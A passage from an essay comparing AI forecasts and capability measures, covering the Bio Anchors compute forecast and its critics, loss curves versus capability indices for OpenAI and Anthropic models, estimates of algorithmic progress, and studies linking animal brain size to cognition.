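| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with a horizon of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with a horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
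| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with a horizon of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than among all possible brains. A human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so the anchor assumes a model with about 750 million parameters, the brain's computing power and a horizon of years. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a network soon, because each parameter would have to be used in millions of operations per step. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. By this reasoning, a model that learns new video games like a person should have cost less than $3 million to train, but several attempts at this kind of learning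 had failed.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor had the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm, which performed about 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time, the total was 10^25 FLOP/s. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. Later accounts sometimes give other figures, including 10^45.

In 2020, even on an optimistic estimate, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. Karnofsky put the cost of training a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks at roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected this training to become affordable over decades. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, that computing would get cheaper, and that developers' budgets would grow.

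Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, summarises the original result as a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Karnofsky's account gives about an 80 percent chance by 2100. When Cotra released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that she hadn't pinned down many of the inputs.

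### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra supposed that an intelligent person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to grow from a newborn into an adult at peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. DeepMind had already used about a tenth as much to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, at a cost of about $1 million.

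Cotra thought 10^24 FLOP was much too low. If it were enough, a company could have trained a transformative model for about $10 million, and she expected somebody would already have done so. Models also seemed to need far more experience than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. Babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and the behaviour of objects, which a model has to learn from nothing. She therefore multiplied 10^24 by 1,000 and then reduced the probability of amounts of compute that developers could already afford, which raised the median to 10^28.

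Google's PaLM, a language model from April 2022, was among the first to pass 10^24 FLOP, with about 2.5 × 10^24. It could explain jokes, and in Google's tests it solved 58 percent of primary-school mathematics problems, about as many as children aged 9 to 12 solve. It did not come close to doing the work of an adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 followed in March 2023 with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 30 lifetimes. OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam but ranked in the bottom 5 percent on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 also did not learn from experience after training.

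By late 2024, models could do some research work. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) cites tests of AI engineering by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The best models matched the scores of human researchers who had about four hours for the same problems. When both had more time, people improved much more than the models. Crox guessed that companies could use such models to automate between 1 and 10 percent of AI research tasks.

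A lifetime of brain computation was therefore not enough to train a model as capable as an adult with the methods of 2022, nor were 30 lifetimes with those of 2023. Cotra's scepticism about the raw figure was justified. But it does not follow that the task always takes more than 10^24 FLOP. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, every adult has learned with about that much computation, though helped by whatever evolution had already built in.

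### Why the forecast ran late

Scott Alexander, a blogger who had reviewed the forecast in 2022, revisited it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, February 2026). He credits Cotra with anticipating the growth in AI investment and the steady returns to larger training runs. He considers the median in the 2050s no longer plausible, since most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

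Such forecasts usually measure progress by effective compute. Open Philanthropy defines this as software quality, times FLOP per dollar, times the dollars spent on the largest training run. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for the same result, effective compute doubles, just as it would if the developer bought twice as many chips.

Alexander reports that the forecast had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, while Crox, using Epoch AI's data, found that it grew 10.7-fold. The raw compute in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, the same as the rate forecast for effective compute, and better algorithms made each FLOP about 3 times as productive every year.

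Cotra was fairly accurate about spending and the price of computing. She left out the length of training runs, which has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*. Her largest error was about algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30 percent a year, when the measured rate was about 200 percent. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Over six years, the value of each FLOP grows about 5-fold at 30 percent a year and about 730-fold at 200 percent.

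Her main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The newest needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Alexander points out that measured progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and that matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

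The study explains only part of the error. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 70 percent a year, more than twice the rate Cotra used. She chose a slower rate because image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, and she expected progress to be harder for a transformative model, which would need many abilities at once. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast.

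In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published an updated model that accounts for AI speeding up its own development. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that the model includes the effects of systems that can automate some hardware and software research before any system can automate all of it. Davidson's best guess was that training a model to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do 20 percent of them. According to Alexander, the update brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043.

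Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data and changed two inputs. The interactive version he used gave full automation of the economy around 2040, with effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. Raising that growth to about 12-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's headline figures, moved the date to late 2034. Lowering only the training requirement, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, moved it to 2032. Making both changes moved it to late 2028. The average across his broader set of scenarios, in some of which growth slows, is 2030.

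### Whether the anchors carry information

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, objected to the whole method. He argued that the computation used by a brain or by evolution reveals little about how much an artificial system will need, because engineers may build it in a completely different way. He also expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander illustrates this with aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build by 1920. No trend in the efficiency of earlier machines would have captured that change. In an earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, Alexander (2022) paraphrases a further complaint, that forecasts based on biology always seem to put AI about 30 years away and will still do so two years before it arrives.

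Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. The evolution anchor is the clearest example. Cotra noted that AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than animals' nervous systems perform in one second. If AI needed as much compute as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. This is a good reason to treat 10^41 FLOP as a generous upper limit, but that limit doesn't support a median forecast of 2050.

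Alexander finds that AI progress has mostly followed measurable trends, with one notable change in 2024, when developers began to let models reason at length before answering. So far, then, the forecast's date has proved too late for reasons other than the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before the 2050s either because existing methods worked sooner than expected or because researchers found better ones. On present evidence, he was right to expect an earlier date, though existing methods have contributed more than he anticipated.

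The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the forecast looks complicated but depends on one or two inputs. He thought the decisive one was Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. If that trend continues for long enough, developers will be able to afford almost any amount of compute, even as much as evolution used. Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is only one of many background assumptions, and that AI now seems likely to arrive before the trend breaks down. But nostalgebraist had also warned that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and this input turned out to matter most.

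Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the related criticism that the forecast's uncertainty range left too little room for an early date. Cotra gave broad probability distributions for the training requirement but used fixed values for how fast algorithms and hardware would improve. Alexander notes that the forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median of current forecasts.

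A simplified calculation shows how much each input matters. Suppose that effective compute was 10^23 FLOP in 2020, about the amount used to train GPT-3, and has grown at a constant rate ever since. It would then reach Cotra's anchors in the following years:

| Anchor | FLOP required | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
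| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later because she expected growth to slow. The evolution anchor is ten trillion times as large as the lifetime anchor, but if growth stays at 10.7-fold a year, their dates are only 12 years apart. For the medium-horizon anchor, the error in the growth rate alone moves the date by 10 years.

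The brain figure affects training compute in two ways in the formula for brain-sized networks, because a model that runs on more FLOP per second also has more parameters and so needs more training examples. If the brain's computing power were ten times Carlsmith's central estimate, training would take about 63 times as much compute. That would delay the date by about three years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster one. Moving from the bottom to the top of his mechanistic range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, would delay it by about 13 years at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one.

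Alexander says the choice of anchors hardly matters, because keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. That is true of this set because its high and low anchors roughly balance. But the training requirement still matters. In Crox's test, lowering it by a factor of 5,000 moved the date by about eight years, more than correcting the growth rate did.

Crox based his lower requirement on existing AI models rather than on biology. He estimated that models of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's estimate of the extra compute needed to reach 100 percent. The 2.5 percent is hard to verify, as Crox admits, but researchers can test it against actual models and revise it. They have no similar way to check whether a transformative model needs a horizon of nine hours or a year.

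*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a 2026 reply, argues that estimating the required compute is the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It is hard to establish that her estimate was wrong before anyone has trained a transformative model. The corrected model's date of about 2030 can't show that her anchors were right either. Many forecasters now expect a similar date, but the forecast event hasn't happened yet. Of the inputs that people can already check, Cotra did well on spending and hardware prices but badly on algorithmic progress, and none of these depends on the brain.

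Cotra's comparison with animal brains did imply something about models' abilities that people could check immediately. She wrote in 2020 that the models of the day should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what they could do. Karnofsky added that models approaching the size of a human brain might soon do anything a person can do with about one second of thought. By Cotra's figures, a mouse has about 10^12 synapses and a transformative model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has fewer parameters than a mouse has synapses, but it can write working programs that would take a person much longer than a second.

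## AI models compared with each other: similar compute, different ability

Brains and computers differ in so many ways that a mismatch between count and ability could have many causes. Comparing AI models with each other is a fairer test of the claim that counts rank systems by ability. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and they learn mainly by predicting text. A parameter or a FLOP also means much the same thing in each model. If ranking by counts works for any systems, it should work for these models.

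### Counts work within one recipe

Counts predict loss well as long as the recipe (the network design, the kind of data and the training method) stays the same. For example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 says the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from much smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with up to a thousandth of the compute. Other abilities were harder to predict. On a task that asks whether a bet was sensible given its odds, regardless of its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

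No single count, such as parameters or compute, is enough to predict a model's ability. Hoffmann and colleagues compared two DeepMind models that had used similar amounts of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their scaling law predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, where lower is better. On MMLU, a test with questions from 57 academic and professional subjects, Gopher scored 60 percent and Chinchilla 67.5 percent. Parameter count alone would rank Gopher higher, but the scaling law correctly favors Chinchilla because it also includes the amount of training data.

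### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

For years the leading companies kept their models' losses secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, broke with this in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The paper argues that progress in AI comes mostly from training better "compressors" and that other methods mostly make use of the intelligence this training produces. Compressing text and predicting it are equivalent tasks. If a model gives the next token a probability of one half, a computer can store that token in one bit. At a probability of one quarter, it needs two bits. A model with a lower loss can therefore compress the same text into a smaller file.

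Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A loss of 0.9 nats is a perplexity of about 2.5, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Pachocki wants companies to use this measure to agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.70 to 0.68.

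Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The curve can rank models, but the loss values matched to particular abilities came from looking at models that already had them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not account for the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

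OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses can't be compared directly, because the companies measure them on different data and some text is easier to predict. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI uses code from its own codebase. If the losses were comparable, the first Claude model, from March 2023, with a loss of 0.313, would be far better at prediction than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, with a loss of 0.761.

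Loss per token also depends on how a company cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same probability to a page of code, so that each has a total loss of 200 nats. If one company's method cuts the page into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the first model's loss is 0.8 nats per token and the second's is 1.0, although they predict the page equally well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of the two loss curves can be compared.

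### Equal losses and unequal scores

To set loss against ability, Kaplan used Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how it works. No single test is suitable for both weak and strong models, because weak models get almost everything wrong on a hard test and strong models get almost everything right on an easy one. The index combines many tests by giving every model a capability and every test a difficulty on the same scale:

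score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Their estimates of C were 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.51 for OpenAI's o3. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2.1 and an α of 5, GPT-4o would score 16 percent and o3 would score 89 percent.

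Epoch AI stretches this scale for its published index, on which leading models score well above 100. The calculation doesn't use training compute, parameters or loss, so the index provides an independent check on all three. The following losses and scores come from Kaplan's charts, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Loss (company's own scale) | Index score |
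|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The three Sonnet models have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 10 points. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it came out in February 2025, predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 12 points is about ten months of progress.

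Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one, which makes comparisons between the companies less reliable. This difference in set-up can't explain why GPT-4.5 scored below o3, since both are OpenAI models. Ho and colleagues also put GPT-4.5 below o3, with capability scores of 2.09 and 2.51. Their formula for converting these scores into task length implies that o3 can complete tasks that take people nearly five times as long as those GPT-4.5 can complete.

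Loss predicts ability much better among models that one company made at about the same time. Kaplan's charts show the loss and score of seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the other pair, an unreleased model from August had a slightly lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower.

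Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single capability score can't fully describe a model's abilities. Claude models, for instance, did better on a programming test than their scores predicted and worse on one that involved images. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's version, also says that the newest models' scores are less certain because most existing tests are too easy for them.

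#### Three years of nearly flat loss

OpenAI's curve provides a longer test. As Don't Worry About the Vase points out, loss differed little between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Ability rose enormously over much of that period. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, which by their formula means tasks about 48 times as long. Some of the improvement in prediction may be hidden, because OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new method fits more text into each token, which tends to raise the loss per token. But this could hardly be the whole reason that loss changed so little while ability rose so much.

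In 2026 the position reversed. Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, and her colleagues found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that capability scores did not speed up nearly as much. A possible explanation for the faster drop in loss, argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once.

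Researchers have not agreed on why the scores lagged behind. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures only prediction, so it doesn't capture this skill.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This changes neither the number of parameters nor the pretraining loss, which the company measures before this stage begins. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

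OpenAI's o1 and o3 also use more computation for each answer. These "reasoning models" write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they reply, in which they can correct mistakes and try different approaches. By the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with 37 billion active parameters uses 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as much, though its parameter count and training compute stay the same.

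Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows the effect of longer answers on their own, because users can turn its extended reasoning on or off. It scored about 50 with reasoning and 41 without on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The parameters were the same in both cases, so the difference can't come from the stored model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved without an extended reasoning mode between its June and October 2024 versions. Ho and colleagues scored the earlier version at 1.81 and the later one, widely called 3.6, at 1.97, although both had the same loss. That gain probably came from training after the pretraining stage.

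Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the part of recent progress that loss does not capture. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured their losses on the same recent texts, corrected for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's index score from its loss and release date.

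The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the scores. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points with each year of release date, while the best score for any open-weight model rose by 13.3 points a year. Improvements that don't show up in loss therefore contributed about half of the progress (range 35 to 75 percent). The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve is misleading because it is based on code. The result may not apply to the leading companies' private models. The calculation also uses release date to represent every improvement other than lower loss, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers.

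Timing also gives some support for the importance of reasoning. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the leading index score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so the match is only rough. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts, notes that Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of progress each roughly doubled once, as one would expect if the two companies had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning at different times.

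### Frontier models shrank after GPT-4

For several years, better models were also much bigger. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. According to press reports, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion in 2023. On that trend, the next leading models would have had 10 trillion or more.

The models that followed GPT-4 seem to have been much smaller. In December 2024 Ege Erdil of Epoch AI used prices and the speed at which models produce text to estimate that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. The companies have not confirmed these figures, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even if both models were twice as large as estimated, they would have fewer than half as many parameters as GPT-4. Ranking the three by parameter count would therefore put GPT-4 first, but Ho and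 colleagues rank it last.

The scaling law helps explain why companies moved to smaller models. A small model trained on more text can match the loss of a larger one, and a model with a tenth of the parameters needs a tenth as much computation for each token it generates. Once millions of people were using models every day, and especially once models began to generate thousands of tokens of reasoning per answer, that saving mattered more than the higher loss from having fewer parameters. Companies could also train small models on text generated by large ones, a technique called distillation.

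Parameter counts have gone up, down and up again since 2023, while the best scores have only risen. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o, and the largest models of 2026 probably have more parameters than those of 2024.

### Leading models below 10^26 FLOP

Training compute seemed a more dependable measure than parameter count because it also reflects the amount of data. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many had taken considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

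GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the Claude models below 10^26 used at most about three times as much. Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, at least five times as much as any of those Claude models. A ranking by training compute would place Grok 4 above them all. Yet any model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must have been more capable than Grok 4, which Ho and colleagues had placed level with o3 and below GPT-5.

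The disclosure also showed how unreliable outsiders' compute estimates can be. Vladimir Nesov, a forecaster who replied to backslashN, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. After the disclosure, he thought several of them had probably taken less than 10^26. Anthropic didn't say which models were below that threshold, and Nesov notes that its largest, the Mythos and Fable models, may have used more. The disclosure is therefore strong evidence against ranking different companies' models by compute, but Anthropic's own largest training runs may still have produced its best models.

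Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, though he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because a company uses most of its computers outside the final training run, to find better methods through experiments, generate training data and run models. A company's total computing power may therefore predict its progress even when the compute in a single run does not.

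Laws that use training compute to decide which models need safety rules face the same difficulty. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this threshold alone could miss some capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic has suggested lowering it to 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do.

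### How fast the methods improve

Better recipes produce more ability per FLOP, so comparing models from different years by compute requires knowing how quickly recipes improve. Published estimates of that rate vary surprisingly widely for such a basic quantity.

The standard estimate comes from Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 collected the losses of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which compute and data become more effective every year, and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about 3-fold a year. This is the 200 percent annual efficiency gain that the Bio Anchors forecast missed. The estimate is based on loss, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else after pretraining. In later work, Ho and colleagues used capability scores instead and estimated about 6-fold a year.

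Measuring how quickly later models catch up with earlier ones gives much higher figures. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, this method takes the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before. The slope of the line through those models gives the rate of improvement. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median rate across scores is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

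These rates depend heavily on which models are available. The calculation gives an improvement of 2-fold a year for one score and about 30,000-fold for another. If the first model to reach a score was inefficient, the next one will seem like a large advance. Removing two models suspected of being inefficient, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, lowers the average to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold.

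Catch-up rates may also exaggerate progress in training methods. A small model may owe its ability to distillation from a large one, whose compute isn't counted. Newer models are more likely to have trained on questions like those in the test, and reasoning models move some of the computation from training to answering. Catching up is also easier than leading, because developers who follow already know that the goal is achievable. A 16-fold rate may therefore describe fairly well how quickly the training compute needed for an existing ability falls, but it is weak evidence of how fast the best models improve.

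Controlled experiments at small scale produce much lower rates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections, taking one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Because the training text varied, they compared the models by scores on ten fairly easy tests rather than by loss. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Together, these gains amount to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

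Patel and Han warn that small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully selected text. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't detect.

An estimate based on the 2024 work put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed the main inventions of the period from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Other inventions in the literature added less than another 10-fold. Most of the remainder came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage is small in small models but becomes very large as they grow.

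Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the idea with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might save a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but three quarters in a run of 10^25 FLOP. The table below uses each annual rate to estimate how much compute it would have taken, with the methods of three years earlier, to match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that rates from different periods still hold, which is doubtful.

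| Basis of the estimate | Improvement per year | Compute needed with methods three years older (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, 2012–2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | At most 1.5-fold | At most 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Small models, 2019–2025 (Patel and Han) | 1.9-fold | 7 × 10^26 |
| Loss, 2012–2023 (the 2024 estimate) | 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Capability scores (Ho and colleagues) | 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^28 |
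| Catching up, 2023–2025, median | 16-fold | 4 × 10^29 |
| Catching up, 2023–2025, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 × 10^31 |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than 60,000. Some of that difference is error, but much of it comes from the estimates measuring different things. Gundlach and colleagues' result also means that no single conversion rate between two recipes can be right at every scale. Researchers could at least train transformers and LSTMs at several sizes and measure how the gap between them changes. Nobody can do that with a human brain, so there is even less basis for converting its synapses or operations into those of a model.

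## Animals compared with each other: neuron counts and ability

Animal brains have far more in common with each other than with computers. They all consist of neurons, most of which signal through synapses, and they share distant ancestors. If counts can rank any systems by ability, they should be able to rank animal brains. Few species have reliable synapse counts, so most studies use brain size instead, and some newer ones use neuron counts.

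### Bigger brains and better scores

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published an unusually broad test of self-control, with 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* (Beran, 2015) describes its two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food out of an opaque tube through the open ends. The experimenter then switches to a transparent tube, and the animal must still go round to an end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food in one place, then watches the experimenter move it to another. It fails if it searches the old place.

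Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best. Brain size relative to body size had no significant effect across all 36 species. But 23 of the species were primates, and the result may depend on them. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) notes that MacLean's team found a significant link between brain size and inhibition in monkeys and apes, but no sign of one in other mammals.

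Studies of primates alone mostly agree with MacLean's. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* describes work from 2007 in which Robert Deaner and colleagues compared eight measures of brain size with an estimate of general ability they had drawn from many laboratory tasks. The size of the whole brain and the size of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of a mammal's brain, both predicted ability well. Measures that corrected for body size did not.

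Van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, also found that species with larger brains did better, in tests of 421 primates from 41 species. Each animal had to remember which of three cups hid a reward after a delay of 0, 15 or 30 seconds. In the 11 species with at least ten animals tested, a doubling of brain mass was associated with about 8 percentage points more correct choices. The link was weaker across all 41 species, many of which had only a few animals tested.

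The details suggest that brain size was not predicting memory itself. Species with larger brains already did better with no delay, when there was almost nothing to remember, and their scores fell about as fast as other species' scores as the delay grew. They may have paid closer attention. Large brains also go with large bodies. *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (2026) found that brain size predicted primates' sensory and motor functions about as strongly as their cognition, and body size slightly more strongly.

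Among people, the link between brain size and test scores is real but weak. The first study to use brain scans, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 in 40 students, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The figure fell as samples grew. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, the same as a smaller analysis from 2015. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, used scans of 13,608 British adults and a test that gave them two minutes to answer 13 reasoning questions. After adjusting for height, age, sex, social background and ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19. They published their analysis plan in advance, which guards against reporting only favourable results.

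At a correlation of 0.24, brain size accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. If both follow a bell curve, then of two people chosen at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher score about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Men have larger brains than women on average, yet the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports very small or no differences between the sexes in mean intelligence.

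### The crows' results

Only seven of MacLean's species were birds, and none belonged to the crow genus. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues therefore gave the cylinder task to 5 ravens, 10 New Caledonian crows and 10 jackdaws, with ten trials for each bird (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). The table compares their scores with some of MacLean's.

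| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| Orangutan | 377.4 | 99.1% |
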